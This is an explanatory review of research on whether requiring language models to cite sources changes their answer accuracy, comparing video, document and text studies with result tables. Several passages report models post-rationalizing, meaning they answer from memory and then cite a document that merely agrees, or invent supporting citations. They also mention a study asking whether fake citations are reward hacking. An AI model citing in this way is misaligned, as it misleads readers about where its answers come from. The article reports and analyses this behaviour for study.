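# Does requiring a language model to cite evidence make its answers worse or better?

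## What it means to require citations, and where the claim comes from

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. People use such models to answer questions about material they supply, such as a contract, a set of web pages or a recorded lecture. The answers are often right, but sometimes the model states, just as fluently, something that the material does not contain. Researchers call this error hallucination. One common remedy is to make the model cite its sources. Citations show the reader where to check an answer, though they do not stop the model from inventing things.

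A citation requirement is an instruction for the model to attach a source to its claims as it writes the answer. The source may be a numbered passage, a page or a few seconds of video. The base condition is the same model answering the same questions without that instruction. Comparing the two shows how the requirement affects the answers, apart from the quality of the citations.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, tested the effect of requiring citations in answers to questions about videos. Accuracy fell slightly on simple questions, a loss they called a "reasoning tax", but often rose on questions that need complex reasoning.

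### The same question, asked twice

Suppose a model receives three short passages about a ferry. According to Passage 1, the ferry carried 41,000 passengers in 2018. According to Passage 2, it carried 3,000 fewer in 2019 because of a month of storms. Passage 3 lists ticket prices. A user asks how many passengers the ferry carried in 2019.

Without a citation requirement, the model might write, "The ferry carried 38,000 passengers in 2019." With one, it might write, "The ferry carried 41,000 passengers in 2018 [1]. In 2019 it carried 3,000 fewer [2]. The total was therefore 38,000."

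Both answers are right. The second is longer and states two premises, each with a citation number the reader can follow, before giving the total. Its last sentence has no citation and needs none, because the model inferred the figure 38,000, which doesn't appear in any passage.

That makes the ferry question a very mild reasoning task, meaning one that requires inference beyond what the source shows or says. "What does a ticket cost?" would be a recognition task, since the model only has to find the price in passage 3 and report it. Wan and colleagues give the example of counting the flags in front of the US Capitol in a picture. The border between the two kinds is blurry, and they classified whole collections of questions rather than individual ones. They used WorldSense, a set of questions about what happens in everyday video and audio, to represent recognition. They used Video-MMMU, which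 is built on professional videos from many disciplines, often with figures and graphs, to represent reasoning. An easy look-up question inside Video-MMMU therefore counts as reasoning in their results.

### Citing during the answer or after it

A model can write its answer and citations in a single pass, as in the ferry example (generation-time citation), or finish an answer without sources and add them in a second pass (post-hoc citation). *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model citing as it writes picks each source based on the text so far and the evidence it has retrieved, while a second pass can examine the complete draft.

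Whether a citation can affect accuracy depends on when the model adds it. A citation in the middle of an answer becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so a "[1]" after the first sentence can change the second sentence, for better or worse. Citations added in a second pass can't change the answer if that pass leaves the wording alone. The post-hoc prompt that Wan and colleagues used forbids any change to the reasoning or the chosen option, so accuracy after the second pass equals accuracy in the base condition by design. Some post-hoc systems also rewrite claims that fail a check, which can change accuracy. Without such rewriting, a reasoning tax, meaning accuracy lost to a citation requirement, can arise only when the model cites while it answers.

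*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) distinguishes prompting a model to cite, where the instructions tell it to add citation labels, from instruction tuning, where developers train it further to add them. The claim about the reasoning tax concerns prompting, and it may not hold for models trained to cite.

### Four things a cited answer can get right or wrong

A worse version of the ferry answer would be "The ferry carried 41,000 passengers in 2018 [1][3]. In 2019 it carried 3,000 fewer. The total was therefore 38,000."

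Its accuracy is perfect, since 38,000 is the right number. Accuracy concerns the answer alone.

Coverage is the share of checkable sentences that have at least one citation. The first two sentences can be checked against the passages, but the third is an inference, so it isn't counted. Only the first has a citation, so coverage is one half.

Citation quality is how well the cited sources support the claims attached to them, and researchers usually measure it by recall and precision. Recall is the share of cited claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. Here it is 1, because passage 1 contains the 2018 figure. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Here it is one half, because the list of ticket prices contributes nothing. The two are usually combined into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about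 0.67 here. Wan and colleagues then multiply F1 by coverage to get a single grade, which would be only about 0.33 for this answer, even though it is entirely correct.

Papers calculate these scores differently. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of questions about long documents, gives an uncited sentence a recall of 0 if it needed a source and 1 if it did not, so its recall score also measures coverage. Under these rules, the same ferry answer has a recall of two thirds and an F1 of about 0.57. Scores calculated under different rules can each be correct, but they should not be compared directly.

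A metric's name is more likely to mislead readers than its formula. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of the correct sources that appear in the response, which is closer to what others call recall. Their human graders also scored "answer correctness", but gave a point only when the cited evidence supported every claim in the text. That score measures citation quality, not how often a model answers the question correctly, so it can't be used to confirm or refute a reasoning tax.

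The fourth property, faithfulness, is the hardest to see. A citation is faithful if it points to evidence that the model relied on, as opposed to evidence that merely agrees with the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the model retrieved.
- It supports the statement.
- It had a causal effect on the statement.

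Most evaluations check the second condition and stop there.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But nearly every model has this fact stored from its training, so it may produce "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite the first one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text which one happened. By the same reasoning, they regard post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design, even when accurate, because the second pass looks for support with no record of how the first pass reached its answer.

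To detect the difference, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the answer or the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model which actor plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there. Inserting text in this way moved the citation to the altered document in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia.

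An answer can have almost any combination of the four properties. The second Ledger answer is accurate and has full coverage, but cites a useless source. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can cite a document that fully supports it, if the document contains the error. We therefore can't infer from higher accuracy under a citation requirement that the model has begun to use its evidence, or from better citations that its answers have improved.

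### Two ways to state the effect

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in the base condition and 66% when it must cite. The simplest measure of the effect is the difference, 66 minus 70, or −4 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues proposed the other measure, the correctness ratio, which is correctness with citations divided by correctness without them, in percent. Here it is 66 ÷ 70, or 94%. A value below 100% means that citing lowered correctness.

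The two measures can give different impressions of the same loss. A weak model that falls from 20% to 16% also loses 4 points, but its ratio is 80% because it has lost a fifth of its original score. The ratio is convenient when the scores are not percentages of right answers, as in *LongCite*. There the model writes a long free-form response, the researchers strip out the citations, and a second model, GPT-4o, rates the remaining text against reference answers. Wan and colleagues instead count how often the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. A ratio of 95% therefore means that ratings fell by a twentieth in *LongCite*, but that the number of right answers fell by a twentieth in Wan and colleagues' test.

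### The claim in its own words

Wan and colleagues built a benchmark called MuRGAt (Multimodal Reasoning with Grounded Attribution), in which a model must cite the exact moment of video or audio that supports each observable claim. They tested models without citations (the base condition), with citations written in the same pass as the answer, and with citations added afterwards. The prompts for the first two conditions both ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is not between a model that explains its reasoning and one that gives only a letter.

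Wan and colleagues state their finding more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction, they write that citing acts as a tax on simple recognition tasks "but scaffolds performance on complex reasoning benchmarks". In the results section, they write more cautiously that the requirement "often" imposes the tax, that the decrease is slight, and that citations "often" improve accuracy on the reasoning set. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71.4% to 70.0% on WorldSense and rose from 85.3% to 86.0% on Video-MMMU, giving correctness ratios of 98% and 101%. They suggest that the overhead of citing hinders simple retrieval, while citing "may scaffold complex reasoning chains". In the abstract, they omit the gain and warn that "enforcing structured grounding often degrades accuracy", which fits a different experiment in the same paper, in which the model had to work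 through a program.

The version of the claim worth testing is the careful one, that requiring citations makes answers worse on recognition tasks and better on reasoning tasks, with a proposed reason for each effect. Any of these four parts could be right while the others are wrong.

The phrase has several meanings. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) uses it for the extra tokens (units of text) a model generates when it reasons at length before answering. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that models trained to reason this way are less likely to say "I don't know".

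### Where the support comes from

Wan and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the tax. Following those references shows that the result has fewer than three independent sources, although there appear to be three: two papers that found the loss in text and a third that found it again in video.

The first paper, *LongCite*, makes the right comparison by testing the same models on the same questions with and without citations. It reports that seven off-the-shelf models were less correct when they cited, with average scores between 86% and 99% of their scores without citations.

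The second is *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the MuRGAt paper. It describes a method in which the model first writes a small program, a list of source sentences to paraphrase, shorten or merge, and then carries it out. The citations come from the record of which sentences were used. The main experiments compare this method with ALCE, an earlier prompting method that also tells the model to cite a passage for every factual claim. Because both methods cite, the comparison cannot measure how citing affects accuracy. If the program method gives slightly less accurate answers, the difference comes from the programs. Human graders did not find its answers less accurate on the dataset where the automatic scores differed most.

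*GenerationPrograms* does say in its introduction that models are more accurate when attribution is not explicitly required, citing "Zhang et al., 2024a". That is *LongCite*, one of three 2024 papers by a Zhang in the reference list. The MuRGAt paper lists *LongCite* under 2025, the year it appeared in a conference volume, so it is easy to miss that both papers cite the same work.

Both references rely on the same measurement, so they count as one piece of evidence. Before MuRGAt, the cited support for the tax was a single study of text.

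That study also supports the claim less well than the citation implies. Zhang and colleagues used questions about one document, questions that draw on several, summaries of government reports, and miscellaneous requests from real users, but did not divide them into recognition and reasoning. They report a loss on most of the test. They attribute it to "distribution shift" rather than an overhead that affects simple tasks. On their explanation, the models do worse because their earlier training contained little text resembling answers with citations, so the format is unfamiliar. If that is the cause, there is no obvious reason to expect the loss only on recognition tasks.

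Wan and colleagues cite no earlier work for the gain on reasoning tasks. They support that half of the claim only with their own results on Video-MMMU.

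## Video and audio questions answered with and without citations

Wan and colleagues put 100 questions from each of two benchmarks to eight models, once without citations and once with them.

An answer to a question from WorldSense, the recognition set, describes a woman in blue overalls who prepares the soil in a wooden planter and sows seeds two inches deep. In an answer to a question from Video-MMMU, the reasoning set, the model states that an electrical circuit has reached a steady state and reads the current through a coil, two amperes, from an oscilloscope screen.

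Three Gemini models from Google and two versions of Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba process both pictures and sound. The other three models, two versions of Qwen3-VL and the smaller Molmo2, process only pictures. This puts them at a disadvantage on WorldSense, where the soundtrack often matters, and they score 50% or less on it even without citations.

In the citation condition, models had to end every sentence containing a factual claim with the type of evidence (visual or audio) and its timestamp in minutes and seconds. The models that cannot process audio received the same rules, including the option of citing audio.

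### The results for all eight models

The table gives accuracy in percent for both conditions and the change in percentage points.

| Model | WorldSense, no citations | WorldSense, citations | Change | Video-MMMU, no citations | Video-MMMU, citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3 | 66.5 | +4.2 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +0.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.0 | 66.2 | −0.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 | −0.8 |
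| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.4 | 70.0 | −1.4 | 85.3 | 86.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 57.0 | 54.0 | −3.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 56.5 | 61.0 | +4.5 | 53.0 | 51.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 50.0 | 48.0 | −2.0 | 53.0 | 55.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 47.0 | 49.0 | +2.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | +9.0 |
| Molmo2 | 41.0 | 40.0 | −1.0 | 50.5 | 44.3 | −6.2 |
| Mean | 56.5 | 56.8 | +0.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 | −0.2 |

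Wan and colleagues illustrate their claim with Gemini-3-Pro and with Qwen3-VL-Thinking's 9-point gain on Video-MMMU, the results that support it best.

If citing evidence hurts recognition and helps reasoning, it should lower a model's accuracy on WorldSense and raise it on Video-MMMU. Only two of the eight models, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-Instruct, showed this pattern, which is the average number expected if each gain or loss were a coin toss. Three models lost accuracy on both benchmarks, and two gained on both. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking showed the reverse pattern, gaining 4.5 points on WorldSense and losing 2 on Video-MMMU.

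The means don't support the claim either. Citing raised mean accuracy by 0.3 points on WorldSense, the recognition set, and lowered it by 0.2 on Video-MMMU, the reasoning set. This is the opposite of the claimed pattern, but both changes are so close to zero that their direction hardly matters. The median change was a loss of 0.9 points on WorldSense and practically nothing on Video-MMMU. There is therefore a faint sign that citing harms recognition, and it is fair to say it "often" lowered accuracy on WorldSense, since it did so for five of the eight models. On Video-MMMU, four models improved and four got worse, so "often harms" describes the result as well as "often improves" does.

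The two largest losses in the experiment were on Video-MMMU, the reasoning set, where Molmo2 fell by 6.2 points and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct by 5. Their correctness ratios were 88% and 89%, much lower than any model's ratio on WorldSense. The case for a gain on reasoning tasks depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking. Without it, the mean change on Video-MMMU would be a loss of 1.5 points.

Wan and colleagues contrast simple retrieval, represented by WorldSense, with complex reasoning, represented by Video-MMMU. Yet without citations, all three Gemini models scored 14 to 22 points lower on WorldSense, the supposedly simple set. Wan and colleagues suspect that the stronger models often answer from knowledge stored in training and then invent the supporting citation. A model that learned how circuits behave in training may need little from the video, so a Video-MMMU question could test its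 stored knowledge more than its reasoning from evidence. With a starting score around 85%, it also has little room to improve. Requiring citations changed each Gemini model's Video-MMMU score by less than a point.

With 100 questions, accuracy should be a whole-number percentage, but Gemini-3-Pro's base score on WorldSense is 71.4%. Some answers probably weren't counted, though the paper doesn't mention any. This might explain the model's drop from 71.4% to 70.0%, the best-known example of a loss. Seventy correct answers out of 98 is 71.4%, and 70 out of 100 is 70.0%, so the entire drop might come from two unscored answers in the base condition. Other fractions give the same percentages, so this is only a possibility.

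### Models that think before they answer

The results make more sense when grouped by model than by benchmark.

Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-VL each come in a Thinking version, trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version without that training. Across both benchmarks, the Thinking versions gained an average of 3.4 points in four results when they had to cite. The other open models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost an average of 2.5 points in six results, and Gemini gained an average of 0.4.

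The Qwen models also allow a closer comparison, because each Thinking version has an Instruct counterpart that answered the same questions. In all four pairings, the Thinking version's accuracy rose more or fell less than the Instruct version's when citations were required. On WorldSense the difference was 7.5 points for Qwen3-Omni and 4 for Qwen3-VL, and on Video-MMMU it was 3 and 7, respectively. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking did lose accuracy on Video-MMMU, but less than its Instruct counterpart.

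This pattern fits the results better than the split between recognition and reasoning, but it deserves more suspicion. It emerged only after the results were in, and if you group sixteen noisy numbers in enough ways, one grouping will look good. All four Thinking results come from one developer's models. One of them is a 9-point gain, and the other three average a gain of 1.5 points. Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro also think before they answer, and Wan and colleagues ran them at the high setting, yet citing barely changed their scores. The pattern is worth testing on new questions with new models, but it isn't established yet.

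Wan and colleagues come close to the same idea in a passage that contains an error. They write that citations significantly boost the accuracy of models with chain-of-thought capabilities (those that reason in steps), and cite a 9-point gain for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking on Video-MMMU. In their results, that model's accuracy falls from 53% to 51%, and the 9-point gain belongs to Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The passage also mentions a very low citation grade of 4.8 (out of 100, combining coverage and citation quality), which does belong to Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, so a reader would think that one model had both the gain and the grade.

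Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations were nearly as bad, however, which makes it harder to argue that citing supports reasoning. On Video-MMMU, the model cited a source for only 23% of its checkable sentences, the lowest coverage of any model on either benchmark, and its citation quality was 15 out of 100. Almost a third of its citations pointed to the soundtrack, which it could not process. Gemini-3-Flash cited a source for 88% of its checkable sentences on the same benchmark, with far better citation quality, but lost 0.8 points.

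The largest gain came from the model that cited least. The instruction to cite may still have helped, perhaps because the model looked harder for evidence while thinking but left the time stamps out of its answer, or because the longer prompt led it to work more carefully. Either way, the written citations are unlikely to have caused the gain. The model may also have been lucky on nine questions.

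### How much thinking is enough

The Gemini 3 models let the user set how much they think, and Wan and colleagues varied this setting while requiring citations throughout. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Thinking effort | WorldSense | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Minimal | 70.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Low | 71.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Medium | 65.0 | 91.5 |
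| Gemini-3-Flash | High | 66.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Low | 62.6 | 83.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | High | 70.0 | 86.0 |

With more thinking, Gemini-3-Pro scored 7.4 points higher on WorldSense and 2.8 points higher on Video-MMMU. Gemini-3-Flash did not improve steadily with more thinking. It was most accurate on WorldSense at low effort and on Video-MMMU at medium effort, which Wan and colleagues call a "sweet spot".

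These results don't show whether thinking changes the effect of citing, because the models ran at the lower thinking settings only with citations. Gemini-3-Pro scored 62.6% on WorldSense at low effort with citations. If it would have scored the same without them, citing had no effect on its score at that setting. If it would have scored 70%, citing lowered its score by 7.4 points. Telling these cases apart would require running each setting both with and without citations.

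Such scores are unstable. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on Video-MMMU rose by 6.1 points between low and medium effort, then fell by 5.5 points between medium and high. The citation requirement changed its score by only 0.8 points.

### A loss of 17 points

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of accuracy, although its main aim was to develop a way to trace each sentence of an answer to its sources. The method reads the model's internal attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the input. To compare this with simply asking the model for citations, the researchers ran the same questions again with a citation prompt and measured accuracy.

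The video test used 300 multiple-choice questions from the NExT-GQA benchmark about silent clips lasting 10 to 90 seconds. Both prompts asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step and end with the letter of an option. The citation prompt added only a request to give the relevant time span, in seconds, after each sentence that used the video.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, answered 72.3% of the questions correctly when it was not asked to cite evidence and 55.3% when it was. Its accuracy with the request was 76% of its accuracy without it, a difference of about 51 more wrong answers out of 300. No model in Wan and colleagues' experiment lost half as much accuracy.

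In an appendix, Yan and colleagues report the same comparison for MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model from another family. Its accuracy on the video questions fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 75.7%. On 249 audio questions from MMAU, a benchmark of audio understanding and reasoning, it fell from 76.3% to 70.7%, or about 14 more wrong answers. The researchers had kept only the MMAU questions whose answer depends on a particular part of the clip.

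Yan and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, and a set of questions about documents, but they don't report accuracy with citations for either, or for Qwen2.5-Omni on audio. With so few results, it would be unwise to treat 17 points as a typical loss, especially since another model lost 1.3 points on the same video questions.

Qwen2.5-Omni's poor result seems to come from difficulty with the request to cite. Only 31% of its video answers contained a valid citation, against 85% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. On audio, 32 of the 120 answers in which it included a time span just repeated the example span from the instructions. A model that copies the example is not following the request, and its reasoning may suffer along with its citations. Some answers may also have been cut off before the model chose an option, because the researchers capped each answer at 512 tokens and the choice came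 on the last line. They do not report how often that happened.

Yan and colleagues did not separate recognition questions from reasoning questions, so their results cannot settle whether citing harms recognition more than reasoning. The results are relevant to the difference between Thinking models and others. The paper mentions no thinking mode for either of its two models, and the cap on length would have left little room for one. Both models lost accuracy in every comparison reported. Together with the six results from Wan and colleagues' Instruct models and Molmo2, this makes nine comparisons for open models other than the Thinking versions. Accuracy fell in eight of them and rose in one, where Qwen3-VL-Instruct gained 2 points on Video-MMMU.

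This result, from different researchers using different questions, modestly supports half of the pattern. It provides no evidence for the other half, that thinking models do better when they cite, because no thinking models were tested.

### Images and documents: tests in which every answer cites

Several recent benchmarks require citations to images or to regions of a page, and they are larger than the video tests. Three of them include no test without citations, so their results can be used to compare ways of citing but not to measure whether requiring citations makes answers worse.

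*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) collected questions that people asked on Reddit about their own photographs. A model receives the question, the photograph and a few retrieved texts and images, then writes a paragraph with citations. The researchers graded each answer for informativeness (whether it covers the needed facts and stays on the subject) and for how well the citations support it.

The study compared a plain citation prompt with a staged prompt that had the model find the relevant documents, extract the useful information, and then write. If finding evidence first helps a model answer, the staged prompt should have given more informative answers. It did for two models, raising informativeness from 32.3 to 38.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4 to 39.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o's informativeness fell from 44.4 to 32.7. Citation support moved in the opposite direction, falling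 for the first two models and rising for GPT-4o.

Song and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between informative answers and well-supported ones. It looks similar to the reasoning tax, but it may be avoidable. When the models first described each retrieved document separately, without seeing the question or the photograph, GPT-4o's citation support under the plain prompt rose from 62.1 to 66.4, and its informativeness stayed about the same, at 44.8.

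In tests on long documents, the model usually has to point to the right place on the right page. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF files that average 41 pages. All 20 models received the same prompt, which always required the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure supporting each claim.

Ma and colleagues noticed that, above a certain level, answers with better evidence also tended to be more accurate. They suggest that finding evidence may help a model answer. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because when a question is easy, it is simple both to find the right passage and to read the answer from it.

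In a follow-up experiment, four models received only the pages that contained the evidence instead of the whole document, and their answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points on a 100-point scale. When a question came with several documents, removing all but the right one raised scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. Because the researchers selected the pages and documents themselves, the experiment shows that models answer better when given the right material, but not that having to cite it makes them more likely to find it.

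A later study, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026), comes closer to a paired test on the same benchmark. It had six open models answer 719 of the benchmark's questions under two citation requirements. In one, the model gave box coordinates, as before. In the other, it quoted its evidence word for word, and separate software found the quotation on the page.

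The six models located between 26% and 47% of the evidence they needed when they cited by quotation, while none located more than about 8% with coordinates. Yet all six models' answer scores fell. Five fell by between 0.1 and 2.3 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 6.2, from 59.6 to 53.4. If citing the right evidence made answers more accurate, such a large improvement in locating it should have raised the scores.

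This shows that citation quality can improve greatly while accuracy stays the same. Looking for evidence could still help, since the models may have searched equally thoroughly in both conditions and only reported the location better in one.

Qwen3-VL-8B's loss also has a likely cause that has little to do with evidence. The loss was concentrated in questions that require a calculation, where the model's score fell by 16.7 points. Liu and colleagues trace this to the prompts. The prompt for coordinates happened to include a worked calculation, and the model imitated it by writing out its own arithmetic. The prompt for quotations asked for a fixed data format, with a field for the answer and a list of quotes. The model tended to put only the result in the answer field, without showing its working, and it got more of the calculations wrong.

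## Text questions answered with and without citations

Researchers have tested citation requirements on text for longer than on video, and with far more questions. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 each compared the same models' answers to the same questions with and without citations. Their results differ on whether citing helps or hurts, even where the studies share models and some of the questions. Much of the difference comes from how each study scored the answers and which baseline it used.

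### The loss, task by task

*LongCite*, the text study that Wan and colleagues rely on, tested seven off-the-shelf models on 1,000 questions about long texts in English and Chinese. In the base condition, a model received only the text and the question. In the citation condition, it also received one worked example and had to divide its answer into statements and cite the range of sentences that supported each one. GPT-4o then rated the answers.

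The questions came from five collections:

- HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one document.
- MultiFieldQA asks about a single document.
- DuReader has Chinese questions about several documents.
- LongBench-Chat consists of 50 requests of the kind real users make.
- GovReport asks for a summary of a government report.

The table gives each model's correctness ratio in percent.

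| Model | HotpotQA | MultiFieldQA | DuReader | LongBench-Chat | GovReport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 95 | 97 | 80 | 75 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 108 | 101 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| GLM-4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 87 | 90 | 95 |
| Mistral Large | 100 | 103 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95 | 100 | 102 | 94 | 84 | 95 |
| GLM-4-9B | 96 | 87 | 72 | 89 | 96 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 87 | 76 | 86 | 80 | 86 |
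| Mean | 99 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 92 |

Ratings fell in 29 of the 35 combinations of model and task, but the losses don't correspond to whether the task requires recognition or reasoning.

Six of the seven models scored slightly lower on HotpotQA when they cited, though scores should have risen if citing helps reasoning. HotpotQA had the smallest average loss, but Claude 3 Sonnet, the only model that improved, reduced that loss considerably. The median ratio of scores with citations to scores without was 99% on both HotpotQA and MultiFieldQA, so citing did about as little harm to questions about one document as to multi-hop questions.

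The loss on DuReader comes mostly from the two smallest models. The other five kept an average of 98% of their base scores. On summaries and user requests, all seven models did worse, and GPT-4o's rating for summaries dropped from 61.3 to 46.0.

Summarization is hard to place on either side of the claimed split, but it requires many citations. In *L-CiteEval*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 23 citations in GPT-4o's summaries and fewer than two in its answers to multi-document questions. The loss may depend more on how often a model has to cite than on how much reasoning the task requires. This is a guess from five tasks, and raters may simply find more to fault in longer answers.

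A model's skill at citing also seems to affect how much its score drops when it has to cite. GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had by far the worst citation quality of the seven, with F1 scores of 27 and 20 out of 100, and both lost more than a tenth of their base scores. Similarly, in the video test, Qwen2.5-Omni had trouble producing valid citations and lost 17 points. GPT-4o is the exception, because it lost as much as GLM-4-9B even though its citation quality was among the best, at 66.

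Newer models have since replaced all seven. Two further models, which Zhang and colleagues trained to cite, scored higher with citations than without.

### The same models, the opposite result

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,080 questions about texts of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. They divided each text into numbered chunks and required the models to cite the chunk numbers. They tested eleven models this way and ran GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B again without citations.

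*LongCite* and *L-CiteEval* both cover the same three models and draw on HotpotQA and GovReport. Citing lowered all three models' scores on both sets in *LongCite* but raised their scores on the corresponding tasks in *L-CiteEval*. One of those tasks combines HotpotQA with a second multi-hop set, and the other combines GovReport with summaries of news and meetings. The table shows each score with citations as a percentage of the score without them.

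| Model | HotpotQA, rated by GPT-4o | Multi-hop questions, scored by word recall | GovReport, rated by GPT-4o | Summaries, scored by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 103 | 75 | 106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 125 | 80 | 114 |
| GLM-4-9B | 96 | 109 | 96 | 117 |

The studies use different citation formats. Small models that can cite a chunk by number might struggle to give the first and last sentence of a supporting passage, which is more work.

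The scoring differs as well. Tang and colleagues compared the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. It is a weak test of a summary. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, scored higher on it than GPT-4o (22.4 against 20.2), so a gain of one to three points doesn't mean much. The ratings in *LongCite* are better evidence about summaries, and they show a loss.

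The gain on multi-hop questions is harder to dismiss. It is a gain in answer recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A model can raise recall by writing more, but padding should also lower precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer.

When GPT-4o cited evidence, its recall rose from 85.1 to 87.4 and its precision fell from 11.1 to 10.3. Longer answers could produce this pattern, so they may explain its small gain. Testing this would require a prompt that asks for more text without mentioning citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented academic references, includes such a prompt.

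For the two small models, recall and precision both rose, so padding can't explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B's recall went from 55.0 to 68.8 and its precision from 4.5 to 7.7.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gains to extra reasoning steps that a model performs when it has to support its statements with evidence. In one example that fits this explanation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to name the type of dance analysis that a certain dancer's teacher created. It first wrote, with a citation, that the dancer trained under Rudolf von Laban. It then wrote, with another citation, that his work laid the foundations for Laban Movement Analysis.

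But a model could write the same two steps without citing anything. If the cited answers contain reasoning that the uncited ones lack, we can't tell from the comparison whether the reasoning or the citations helped.

These results also don't show how requiring citations affects thinking models, which looked promising in the video tests. Tang and colleagues tested one, o1-mini, but only with citations, and the other three text studies tested none. More recently, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported in *C$^2$-Cite* that a version of Llama 3 trained with citations gave less correct answers than a version trained without them.

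### Citing each step of a multi-hop answer

Separating the effect of citing from the effect of reasoning aloud requires a baseline in which the model reasons aloud without citing. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners*.

One of their questions asks for the genre of the record label of the band that played the Crush Tour. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes that the band was Bon Jovi, that Bon Jovi's label is Island Records, and that the genre of Island Records is jazz. With chain-of-citation prompting, the model adds a document number to each step. With chain-of-quote prompting, it also copies a few words from the document. With a fourth prompt, the model gives only the answer.

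The researchers gave the models five worked examples and mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. They used 500 test questions from each of three multi-hop datasets and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The table shows the percentage of right answers for two commercial models of the time, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Claude-instant.

| Model and dataset | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of citation | Chain of quote |
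|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, MuSiQue | 15.8 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| ChatGPT, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 54.0 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 51.0 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude-instant, MuSiQue | 26.2 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| Claude-instant, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.0 | 40.8 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Claude-instant, HotpotQA | 54.4 | 20.2 | 54.2 | 50.8 |

On MuSiQue, ChatGPT scored 21.2 points higher when it reasoned in steps with citations than when it gave the answer alone. Reasoning in steps accounted for 20.4 of those points, and citing for 0.8. Without a test of reasoning without citations, the whole gain would have appeared to come from citing.

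Across the three datasets, ChatGPT scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher with citations than with plain chain of thought, or one to nine more questions out of 500. Li and colleagues describe their results as averages of three trials, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 500. Averages would rarely come out that way, so these look like single runs.

Claude-instant gained far more from citing, but partly because its baseline, reasoning in steps without citations, scored so low. It scored 54.4% on HotpotQA when answering directly and 20.2% when reasoning in steps. On comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, step-by-step reasoning got only 4.5% right, much worse than guessing, probably because the model often failed to end with an answer that the scoring could match. Citing raised its HotpotQA score to 54.2%, no better than answering directly.

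On the other two datasets, citing beat both alternatives by about 6 points or more. These two results are the best evidence in the text studies that citing improves answers on reasoning tasks, though both come from one old model.

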